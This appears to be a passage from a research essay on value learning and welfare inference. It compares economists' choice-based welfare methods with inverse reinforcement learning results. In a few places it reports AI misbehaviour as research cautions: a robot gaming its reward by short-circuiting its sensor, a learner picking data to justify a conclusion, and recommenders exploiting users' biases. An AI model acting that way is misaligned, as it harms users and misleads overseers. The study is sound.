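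The model reveals nothing about the preferences of someone whose choices are perfectly consistent. Removing an option she didn't choose never changes what she picks, so she may be noticing only the options she picks. P* gives her an ordinary complete ranking. In 2007, Green and Hojman explained inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences, and ranked one option above another only when all those preferences agreed. Bernheim and Rangel criticize this method on related grounds, because it doesn't generally match standard welfare analysis even when the person chooses rationally.

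### Choosing between the approaches

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, make the general case for using models but recognise that models bring their own problems. The supermarket example supports their case. If an analyst applies P* there without asking what the shopper noticed, he implicitly assumes that she noticed everything. A stated model makes such assumptions visible, and sometimes the data can refute them. But if her choices are consistent within at least one frame, they cannot refute the assumption that one frame is undistorted.

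Bernheim accepts that such models can be compelling in some settings, but objects that they require a thorough understanding of how people make decisions. Economists usually lack this understanding, so analysts have to take strong positions on weak evidence. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that a preference model that merely summarises choices can't show which of two conflicting choices is the better guide to welfare. For example, if a person reports the rankings cbad and dbac, an analyst who assumes that one of them is correct concludes that b is better than a, while one who uses Rubinstein and Salant's model of large mistakes concludes the opposite. Both assumptions fit the reported rankings, so the analyst needs other evidence to decide between them.

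*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that attempts to reconstruct what people would prefer without distortions assume an inner rational agent. This criticism also applies to P* if we interpret it as evidence about a true utility function that one frame reveals, but not to P* as Bernheim and Rangel define it.

An analyst who can't decide between models can keep more than one. Rubinstein and Salant suggest rejecting the models that the data contradict, then taking the union of the rankings that could be the true one under each remaining model. For the person who reported cbad and dbac, if the analyst keeps both the model of large mistakes and the assumption that one report is correct, the candidates are cbad, dbac, cabd and dabc. For every pair of options, at least two of these rankings disagree about the order.

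## What follows when nothing is assumed about rationality

An analyst who keeps several models of how people err also keeps more candidate rankings, and fewer comparisons hold across all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann worked out what happens when the analyst keeps every possible model. They assume he knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so he can already predict what she will do in any situation. He still needs to know her reward because he wants to act on it.

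### Every reward fits

A person is modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward with values between −1 and 1 and p is a behaviour model that maps rewards to policies. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a behaviour model p such that (p, R) fits π. To prove it, let p be the model that outputs π for every reward, so that p(R) = π for any R.

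Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs out of nothing but the policy. For the woman who goes to work, they are:

| Pair | Reward for staying, going, working | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | follows her policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 0, 1, 1 | takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0, −1, −1 | takes the lowest immediate reward |

If nothing is assumed about her rationality, she may care about nothing, want exactly what she does, or hate it and always pick the action she likes least. A value learner that adopted the last explanation, the anti-greedy pair, would keep her at home.

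Watching her in more environments doesn't help. When the road to work closed, her behaviour ruled out some rewards only because the observer assumed she chose perfectly. Without that assumption, he can extend all three pairs to cover whatever she does next.

When nothing is assumed about rationality, the feasible reward set contains every reward, so for each reward R it also contains −R. If x scores higher than y under R, then y scores higher than x under −R. The unanimity ranking is therefore empty, and the observer can't conclude that any option is better than another.

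### What caution can guarantee

The observer might stop trying to identify the reward and look for a policy that does tolerably well under every possible one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on this for agents whose reward signal may be false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Whether the robot stays there or bakes cakes instead, the reward for the activity it chooses may be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, whose unknown behaviour model distorts their reward much as the faulty sensor distorts the robot's.

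The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose the learner follows a policy that scores J under R, where the best possible score is M and the worst is m. Its regret under R is M − J. Under −R, the policy scores −J and the best possible score is −m, so its regret is J − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, taking the R with the widest gap gives

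$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward gives it at least half the largest possible regret, and nothing the person does can rule that reward out.

Suppose the learner decides whether the woman stays at home or goes to work. If staying is worth 1 and going and working are worth −1 each, staying scores 1 and going scores −1. The opposite reward swaps these scores, so either choice has a worst-case regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin once to decide between them lowers the worst-case regret to 1, the lowest the bound allows. But the learner would toss the same coin if she had stayed at home every day, so this most cautious policy doesn't use her behaviour.

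Other kinds of caution can do better, but they start with more information. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, rewards an agent for a specified task and penalises it for changing its ability to pursue other goals. This produced conservative, effective behaviour in small simulated worlds even when the other goals were random. The designers still had to specify the task and hope that preserving the agent's ability to pursue random goals would also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

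### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The observer might instead favour the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A program for any pair that fits the policy can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the pair's behaviour model to its reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If all these instructions take at most c bits, no pair that fits is more than c bits simpler than any of the degenerate pairs.

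Adding two minus signs turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p is the model whose output for any reward is p's output for the opposite reward. The true reward and its opposite therefore belong to pairs of nearly equal complexity.

Both results depend on c being small, and c depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic instructions are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A NeurIPS 2018 referee complained that their draft put no upper limit on the constant, and that the number of pairs counted as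 "simplest" grows exponentially with it.

The referee's complaint weakens the claim about degenerate pairs more than the claim about opposites. If c is 10 and the observer halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit, the true pair could start out anywhere from 1,024 times less probable than its opposite to 1,024 times more probable. Her behaviour can never change these odds, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. The odds would depend entirely on how the language encodes minus signs, and to choose a language because it favoured the right pair, a programmer would already have to know which pair was right.

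Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they state this only as a conjecture. The true pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, although people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. The referee called the claim about complexity a strong assumption that the draft hadn't justified, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

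The argument leaves a gap, because human behaviour is very complex and the shortest program for it might work by applying the true behaviour model to the true reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair. But the opposite pair would still be about as simple as the true one, which is enough to mislead a learner. In physics, a theory rewritten with two minus signs that cancel makes the same predictions, so nobody has to choose between the versions. A value learner discards the behaviour model and maximises the reward, so the minus sign in the behaviour model no longer cancels the one in the reward.

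Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that including a program's running time in the measure doesn't solve the problem. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex behaviour models favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

### Choice as the standard

Economists face the same problem. Bernheim pointed out in 2008 that analysts who won't rule out "masochistic" decision processes, which pick the worst option, can't distinguish good from bad.

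Ruling out such processes isn't enough, as Bernheim shows with present focus. The person who values anything in the future at 95% of its value now, however far away it is, is again an example. Her choices fit two different explanations. If the 5% discount is a mistake, a benefit 30 days away is worth as much to her as one today. If she instead has a true discount of 5% a day and worries irrationally about the distant future, that benefit is worth only 21% as much.

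Assuming perfect rationality doesn't fully solve this problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, note that any behaviour is consistent with utility maximisation, whatever one claims about which situations are good for a person. The menu itself may affect a person's welfare without changing what she picks from it, as with the woman who splits money to avoid guilt.

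Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by treating choice itself as the standard of welfare, not as evidence of a hidden reward. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same choices from every menu in every frame, so they give the same P*. If the woman always goes to work when she could stay at home, P* ranks going above staying, whether she loves work or hates it and picks what she hates.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a question that Bernheim and Rangel choose not to ask. Other analysts assume a model of behaviour, whereas Bernheim and Rangel adopt the normative premise that choices in the welfare-relevant domain should guide us. The premise resembles the greedy pair, under which the person values whatever she does and so never errs. If the analyst treats P* as evidence about a true utility function, he again needs an assumption about people, such as that one frame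 is undistorted.

A value learner that uses a person's choices as its standard usually gets a nonempty ranking, and it can check its predictions about her choices. However, it cannot improve on any choice it accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming people and coping with new environments among the main reasons to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour. A learner without a reward can still predict what she would choose in a new environment, but it has no account of what she is trying to achieve there.

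Unlike an analyst who works from a fixed record, a value learner may be able to change the choices it learns from. Suppose it can show a person an advert that makes her buy whatever the advert promotes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that her behaviour then fits two accounts, one in which the advert changed what she wants and another in which it overrode what she wants. If choice is the welfare standard, the advert is one more frame, and adding choices made under it to the domain can only remove welfare comparisons. Someone other than the learner has to fix the domain, however, because a learner that could choose it could keep only the purchases made after the advert and conclude that she wanted the product.

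The main objection to this stance is that people's choices can be mistakes by their own standards. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They exclude such choices from the domain because the pedestrian wasn't paying attention to the traffic. This is sensible, but behaviour alone doesn't justify it, since someone who wanted to be hit might step out in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel still need an assumption about error, which they make when they choose the domain.

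Some mistakes, such as procrastination, involve no misperception. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early proposal by Armstrong, adds the example of people who are prejudiced but don't want to be. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes deferring only to choices that people would want themselves to repeat at the time of the evaluation. An observer has to ask them and let their answers overrule their choices. This would work for a procrastinator who regrets the delay. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so the answers may depend on the frame too.

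### Supplying the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation can't supply. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a single such assumption is enough to reveal a mistaken belief. A woman bets on a fair coin. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She gives up money to bet on tails, and after three tails she gives up money to bet on heads. If we assume that the earlier flips don't affect how much she values money, she must believe that the other side is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.

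The observer can then use her mistake to learn her tastes. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Because she expects tails, she is in effect choosing four oranges over five apples, so she likes oranges better. All this depends on the assumption about money. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that her bets also fit a rational person who enjoys betting on tails after three heads.

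Observing the person's brain might provide some of the missing information. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, and have calculated that his cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are stronger. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which reward was hers. But we would first need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and behaviour doesn't show that either.

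Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats preferences as something we attribute to a person to work out what to maximise for her. In his earlier proposal, something counts as a bias only if the person would endorse calling it one. Under that test, even sensible general rules need exceptions. Most people would agree that their choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on a third they don't take, but someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks this rule for a good reason.

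Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. One label might be that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They think a complete list of these assumptions would be far too long to write by hand, so programmers would have to add them by trial and error while the system pursued the wrong goals.

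Gorman and Armstrong also warn against learning people's biases before working out their values. They simulated systems that recommend videos to 150 users, where some features of a video matched a user's preferences and others exploited the user's biases. A system that knew both and tried to maximise viewing got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. When a system always picked the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but were better off. Among systems that started with partial knowledge, those that knew users' biases harmed them more than those that knew their preferences. This follows partly from the assumption that users gain nothing from having their biases exploited.

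Because behaviour alone is not enough to identify rewards, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled. It uses people's behaviour on these tasks to train a learner that maps behaviour directly to rewards, without an explicit model of behaviour. The labels rule out the opposite reward on the training tasks. Applying the learner to other tasks requires assuming that people make similar mistakes there, which is hard to check for goals that nobody can label.

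A limit on error can also rule out the opposite reward. For all their positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward signal is correct in some known situations and wrong in at most a fixed number of others. Where the signal is known to be correct, a high signal means a high reward, so the agent can reject the opposite reward without knowing how errors arise elsewhere.

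## Sets built on weak limits to human error

A suboptimality tolerance limits only how much reward a person loses through her mistakes. It assumes something about her rationality without specifying an exact formula for her mistakes. Kim and colleagues build their sets of rewards on such limits.

### Tolerances as linear constraints

Suppose an analyst has watched several demonstrators who share one true reward but may all be choosing badly. Write d_k for the occupancy measure of demonstrator k, ε_k for the suboptimality tolerance he declares for her, and r·d for the score of a policy with occupancy measure d under reward r. The set contains every reward for which

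$$\max_{d}\ r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

The left-hand side is her regret, the amount by which the best policy beats hers. If her regret is at most ε_k, then no policy beats hers by more than ε_k. Each comparison with another policy is a linear inequality in the rewards. By adding one unknown per situation, Kim and colleagues reduce these comparisons to a linear program with one inequality for each demonstrator and one for each situation and action. To give the tolerances a fixed meaning, they consider only rewards that are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all situations and actions. Regret then cannot exceed 1, so a tolerance of 1 excludes none of these rewards.

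In the office example, let D again be the score of going to work minus the score of staying at home. The analyst sees one woman go and gives her a tolerance of 0.1, so D is at least −0.1. He sees another woman stay home and gives her a tolerance of 0.3, so D is at most 0.3. He keeps the rewards for which D is between −0.1 and 0.3.

### When another demonstrator helps

A new demonstrator adds a constraint, which shrinks the set if and only if her regret exceeds her tolerance under at least one reward still in the set.

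Finding that largest regret takes a search, but the shrinkage theorem of Kim and colleagues gives a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 50 combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends 40% of her discounted time on other combinations. The set is sure to shrink if her tolerance is below 0.4/50, or 0.008. This is because the set included a reward of 1/50 for each of the 50 visited combinations and zero for the rest, under which the earlier demonstrators all get the maximum. The newcomer gets only 60% of the maximum, a regret of 0.008, so a smaller tolerance excludes this reward.

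She therefore has to do something new and do it well. The test becomes very strict in large environments because there are so many familiar combinations.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure a set's error by the largest regret that the truly best policy has under any reward in the set. Their two recovery theorems bound this error, provided the declared tolerances don't exclude any reward the analyst hopes to recover.

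The first theorem applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators is close to the best policy. Suppose the averaged occupancy measure differs from the best policy's by a total of 0.06, and the tolerances average 0.02 under the same weights. Then the error is at most 0.08. The average has a regret of at most 0.02 under any reward in the set, and since no reward exceeds 1, switching to the best policy changes the score by at most 0.06.

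The second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to the best policy. Suppose A is the best of three routes to work, and the only demonstrator takes B with a tolerance of 0.3. Rewards of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C correctly rank A first and give her a regret of 0.3, which is within her tolerance. Another candidate wrongly ranks C first, with rewards of 0.35 for A, 0 for B and 0.65 for C. It widens A's lead over B to 0.35 and puts C another 0.3 ahead of A, so her regret is 0.65 and the analyst rejects the candidate.

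The theorem shows that the set's error is at most δ if, for every candidate reward that gives the best policy a regret above δ, there is a demonstrator for whom two conditions hold. Her regret under some correct reward must be within δ of her tolerance, and the candidate must widen the best policy's lead over her.

This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. A candidate that rewards only route C gives A a score of zero, so it can't widen A's lead over anyone, however many demonstrators the analyst adds. It also gives A a regret of 1, so the theorem's error bound can't fall below 1 in this example. The analyst would still reject that candidate, because B also has a regret of 1 under it. A set can therefore be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees, and support for combining demonstrators with narrow skills comes mainly from experiments.

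### A grid with portals and a model with tools

In the first experiment, a demonstrator crosses a 20-by-20 grid to reach a corner. Twenty portals carry her from one square to another, and if she doesn't know a portal, she takes the best route without it. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all twenty. In the other series, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy inference, which fits one reward to all the behaviour by assuming soft optimality. The table gives the regret of the best policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

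| Series and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy does badly because poor demonstrators can outweigh good ones. Suppose one person nearly always picks the better of two options and many others always pick the worse. With a tolerance of 1, the others don't affect the feasible set. But maximum entropy tries to fit a total that includes everyone's choices, so with enough poor demonstrators it ranks the worse option higher. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen even when their first theorem guarantees a tiny error.

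The second experiment used arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers, then tested how often it scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With their method the average was 70.2%, and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. With maximum entropy the average was 32.3%, worse than the 50% they expect from a constant reward.

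These are good results for learning from people who each know only part of a task, but they test one chosen reward rather than the whole set. From all the rewards that fit, the method picks the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a deliberately poor baseline policy. This adds a second assumption, that the demonstrators are much better than the baseline. The grid experiment needed some rule like this, because a constant reward would have scored a perfect zero in the table while giving no guidance.

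### Limits on losses do not rank policies

Kim and colleagues point out that their set always contains the constant reward. A stronger limit, which they don't state, follows from the definitions. If every tolerance is positive, the constraints can't rank any two policies with different occupancy measures.

To prove this, take any reward r and blend it with the constant reward c:

$$r_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,c+\lambda\,r.$$

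All policies score the same under c, because every policy's shares of time add up to 1. The blend therefore ranks policies exactly as r does but multiplies every regret by λ. No regret under r exceeds 1, so if λ is the smallest tolerance, every demonstrator's regret under the blend is within her limit and the blend belongs to the set. Since r can be any reward, the set contains, for every possible reward, one that ranks policies the same way but with regrets scaled down by λ.

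If two policies have different occupancy measures, each spends more time than the other on some state-action pair. A reward given only for that pair favours the policy that spends more time on it. The set contains scaled-down copies of both such rewards, so the unanimity ranking is empty, as it is when the observer assumes nothing about rationality.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the analyst rejects a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for everything else, because it gives the woman who goes to work a regret of 1. Mixing one part of that reward with nine parts of the constant reward gives 0.4 for staying and 0.3 each for going and working. Her regret is then exactly 0.1, so the analyst must keep the mixed reward, even though it still implies that she should have stayed at home.

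Exact recovery is also impossible when all tolerances are positive. The set always contains a scaled-down reward function under which another policy scores higher than the best one, so the error can't reach zero unless the analyst assumes that at least one person makes no errors.

If the tolerances are correct, a learner that copies demonstrator k has regret of at most ε_k under the true reward, whatever that reward is. Without any assumption about rationality, the best guarantee was half of the largest possible regret. A tolerance of 0.1 gives a far better guarantee, but the learner can't determine from the constraints which changes would improve on the demonstrator.

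### What a known gap adds

The analyst can recover some comparisons if one demonstrator is known to do better than another by at least a certain amount. Kim and colleagues add this as another linear constraint. If A beats B by at least 0.3, the constraint excludes every reward that gives a smaller gap, including the constant reward and copies of the other rewards that are scaled down too far. Minimum gaps also add up, so if B beats a fourth route by at least 0.1, A beats that route by at least 0.4.

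Tolerances can then contribute to the ranking. Suppose A beats B by at least 0.3, and a third driver takes C with a tolerance of 0.2. The best route is at least as good as A, and C is within 0.2 of the best, so C beats B by at least 0.1, although nobody compared B and C. By the same argument, a demonstrator whose tolerance is smaller than a known gap between two others ranks above the worse of the two.

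The gap is hard to determine. Kim and colleagues suggest using people's pairwise comparisons, like those that companies collect to train language models. But these comparisons are choices too, and a mistaken one adds a false constraint. If a comparison shows only that one demonstrator is at least as good as another, without a positive margin, the set also includes the constant reward again.

Knowing that someone chooses badly can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Lazzati and colleagues let the analyst set a lower limit on regret as well as an upper one, and any positive lower limit excludes the constant reward. If the analyst knows that the woman who goes to work loses at least 0.05 by doing so, staying must be better, because it is her only alternative. With three options, the analyst would know only that at least one of the other two is better.

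Another remedy is to require that any action no demonstrator takes be worse than the best action by a fixed margin. The demonstrators then rank above policies that take such actions often enough. This requirement would be wrong for the supermarket shopper who never reaches the second aisle, where her favourite product is.

### Is it model-free?

A tolerance for error is a behaviour model in the sense used here, since for each reward it allows some policies and forbids others. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call their framework "model-free" because it needs no formula for the probability of each mistake. The analyst also has to know which policies were available to the demonstrators and assume that they all want the same thing. If the woman who stays at home likes it there, he will treat her preference as an error.

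The analyst also needs a way to set the tolerances. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose values and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. This is reasonable when the correct answer is known, as in arithmetic, but to check a reward learned from someone's working life, the analyst would already need to know what is good for her. In both experiments the researchers set every tolerance to 0.1, for the optimal traveller as well as for those who knew one portal.

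An analyst may never learn from the data that a tolerance is too low. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for staying and 0.2 each for going and working. The woman who goes to work has a regret of 0.4, so a tolerance of 0.1 excludes the true rewards. The analyst will believe that copying her loses at most 0.1 in reward, when it loses 0.4. He would notice the error if the set were empty, but it never is, even at a tolerance of zero, because everyone has zero regret under the constant reward.

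Bernheim and Rangel give analysts similar control by letting them delete suspect choices from the welfare-relevant domain. In both methods, one adjustment determines how much can be inferred from the behaviour, and its justification has to come from outside the choices being judged.

### One expert who never errs

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, make the stronger assumption that one of the demonstrators is optimal. Their example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and newcomers. The analyst knows an upper limit on how much worse each weaker driver does than the best one from any starting situation.

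In the simplest example, the expert chooses the first of two actions, so the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's. A weaker driver chooses the second and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, so the second action's reward is at most 0.2 lower. From the expert alone, the analyst knows only that the loss from an untaken action is zero or more. The weaker driver's choices add an upper limit on that loss, but only for actions that she takes and the expert doesn't. They add nothing if she drives exactly like the expert or if the limit on her loss is as large as any possible loss.

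Estimating the smaller set takes more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that in some problems the required number of observations grows as the weaker drivers' actions become less predictable, because the analyst has to estimate how often they take each action.

The expert's policy is at least as good as any other under every reward in this set. But the weaker drivers add no further comparisons between policies if their limits are positive, because we can again blend any reward that makes the expert optimal with enough of the constant reward to bring the weaker drivers within their limits, without changing the ranking. The weaker drivers therefore help the analyst judge how bad a mistake might be, but not find a better policy.

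### A list of possible errors

Another approach allows several models of behaviour and assumes that one of them is right. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer a person's tastes and errors together. Their models let her be consistent over time or discount hyperbolically, foresee her own temptation or not, hold false beliefs, and make random slips.

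In their main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She could have gone to a closer branch if she had simply wanted a doughnut, and she would have walked on if she had simply wanted the café. Her path makes sense if she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee that she would give in. The café must then be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not by enough for her to resist.

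The preference inferred in this way can differ from what a person chooses most of the time. In another example, a person eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet the model gives a probability of 59% that she prefers the café. A model without temptation concludes that she prefers doughnuts. When the researchers showed 120 people paths like Alice's, they rated temptation highest as an explanation. This is evidence that people reason about others in the same way, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are correct.

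The 59% depends on the prior probability of each kind of error. A more cautious analyst could drop these probabilities and take the union of the models' feasible sets, which contains the true reward if at least one model is correct. But if the analyst allows for both temptation and frequent random slips, he can't tell whether the person who ate doughnuts twice prefers them to the café.

False beliefs cause similar trouble even when the rewards are known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that chooses perfectly and has learned the effects of two treatments. It must then treat patients who also take a drug for blood pressure. Its past choices fit different beliefs about how blood pressure matters, and some of these beliefs favour one treatment while others favour the other. An observer can rule out a treatment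 only if another looks better to the system under every set of beliefs that fits its past choices.

### Models that are only slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate study when a standard model that is only nearly right still gives nearly the right reward. They prove that, for an observer who only wants to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer whenever the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in each situation. The size and pattern of her mistakes don't otherwise matter.

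This assumption needs no number, yet it identifies the best policy, which positive tolerances can't do. If the woman goes to work on 90% of mornings, the assumption implies that going is better. But it fails for habitual mistakes, such as putting off saving in most months.

Other errors do far more damage. The model of perfect choice tolerates no misspecification, and reward shaping makes all the standard models sensitive to tiny errors in the discount factor. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and adds a bonus of 1,000 for reaching the office. The original rewards of 0.5 for staying, 0 for going and 1 for working become 0.5, 900 and −99. Going to work still scores 0.9 with a factor of 0.9, but about −9 with a factor of 0.91, so staying becomes the better choice.

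*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also studies small errors in the observed policy. These can be just as harmful in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. The proof uses rewards close to zero, where opposite rewards produce almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest requiring a minimum size, which would also exclude the smallest scaled copies of a reward from a set built on tolerances.

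A tolerance can allow for a small error of this kind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the discount factor from 0.91 to 0.9 changes any policy's score by at most about 0.04. If a woman plans perfectly with a factor of 0.91 and the analyst uses 0.9, her regret is therefore at most about 0.08. A tolerance of 0.09 would keep her true reward in the set, but the analyst gives up the ranking by using one.

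Hyperbolic discounting is harder to accommodate. Before setting a tolerance for a person who buys a gym membership and never goes, the analyst must decide whether to measure her regret on the day she joins or the day she stays home.

### Assumptions about tastes

The analyst can also make assumptions about what people want. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income-leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, starts by assuming that people prefer more income and more leisure, and leaves open how they trade one for the other. Earlier studies of labour supply had made much stronger assumptions, which he considers unfounded. He finds that the analyst can sometimes use a person's working hours under the present tax to narrow down the hours she would work under a new one. Whether this is possible depends on the two tax schedules and her present hours.

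Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour, pays no tax and works 40 hours a week. The government proposes to tax her pay at 25% and give her $200 a week. At 40 hours she would still take home $800, so her old choice remains available. Working longer would bring in less than it did before, and she already turned it down then. So she won't work more than 40 hours, but she might work any number below that. The government would collect $5 for each hour and pay out $200, so it would lose between nothing and $200 a week. Without the grant, her old choice would no longer be available, and her past behaviour would put no limit on her hours.

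To narrow such ranges, Manski also assumes that groups facing different options have the same distribution of tastes, and then restricts the shape of that distribution. This usually still leaves a range for both tax revenue and welfare, so Manski warns that it may not be possible to rank the policies.

The basic assumption about tastes is enough to rank some options without evidence from behaviour. A job with more pay and more free time is better for the woman even if she turns it down. But the 40-hour limit depends on her choosing perfectly. If she sometimes makes small mistakes, she might work 45 hours under the new tax, and the government could gain $25 a week from her.

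## Choosing an action when the reward is known only as a set

A government that can't rank two taxes still has to act, even if it only keeps the tax it already has. A value learner with a set of candidate rewards is in the same position. It can discard any plan that scores worse than another under every reward in the set. Usually several plans remain, each best under a different reward. To choose among them, the learner needs a decision rule as well as the set.

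### Five rules and three plans

Suppose only two rewards fit a person's behaviour, and the learner can carry out one of three plans for her.

| Plan | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A cautious learner can start from a baseline plan and leave it only for a plan that scores at least as well under every reward and better under at least one. It could move from C to A or B, but it would not move between A and B, because A is better under reward 1 and B under reward 2.

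Three other rules need no baseline. Under maximin, the learner takes the plan whose lowest score is highest. Under minimax regret, it takes the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Under averaging, it weights the rewards (equally here) and takes the plan with the highest weighted average score. The learner takes B under all three. It can also ask the person which plan she wants.

Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, consider the same choice in medicine, where the data may give only a range for each treatment's effect. They describe maximin as the pessimist's rule and minimax regret as the opportunist's. They prefer minimax regret because a pessimist will pass over a promising treatment merely because its effect is uncertain. An optimist would choose the option with the highest possible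 score, which here is A.

A learner that tries to minimise its largest regret may do better still by randomising. If it picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, its expected regret is 2.4 under either reward, compared with a largest regret of 4 if it always picks B.

### Behaviour fixes neither the scale nor the zero

A person who chooses perfectly would behave in the same way if we multiplied her reward by a positive number or added a constant to it. We can therefore rescale or shift either reward in the table without changing how well it fits. But doing so can change what the learner does:

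| Change to the scores | Maximin | Minimax regret | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| Divide reward 2 by 4 | B | A | A |
| Subtract 10 from reward 1 | A | B | B |
| Divide reward 1 by 10 | A | B | B |

Dividing reward 2 by four cuts A's regret under that reward from 6 to 1.5, which is less than B's regret of 4 under reward 1. Subtracting 10 from reward 1 changes no regrets, but reward 1 now gives each plan its lowest score, so a maximin learner uses only reward 1. In every row, the unanimity ranking places C below A and B but does not rank A against B.

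One remedy is to rescale each reward so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan is chosen. With the original three plans, all three rules lead to B after rescaling. Adding a plan D, worth 0 under reward 1 and −40 under reward 2, widens the range of reward 2 so much that A scores 0.875 under it and B scores 1. All three rules then lead to A.

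The learner could instead choose the plan that scores higher under more of the rewards, regardless of the margin. This would require weights on the rewards, because a feasible set normally contains infinitely many of them, and behaviour doesn't supply the weights either. The Boltzmann model fixes the scale only if the analyst knows β, and it doesn't fix the zero point. So any rule that chooses between A and B by comparing scores across rewards needs a common scale or a common zero point, which must come from a source other than behaviour.

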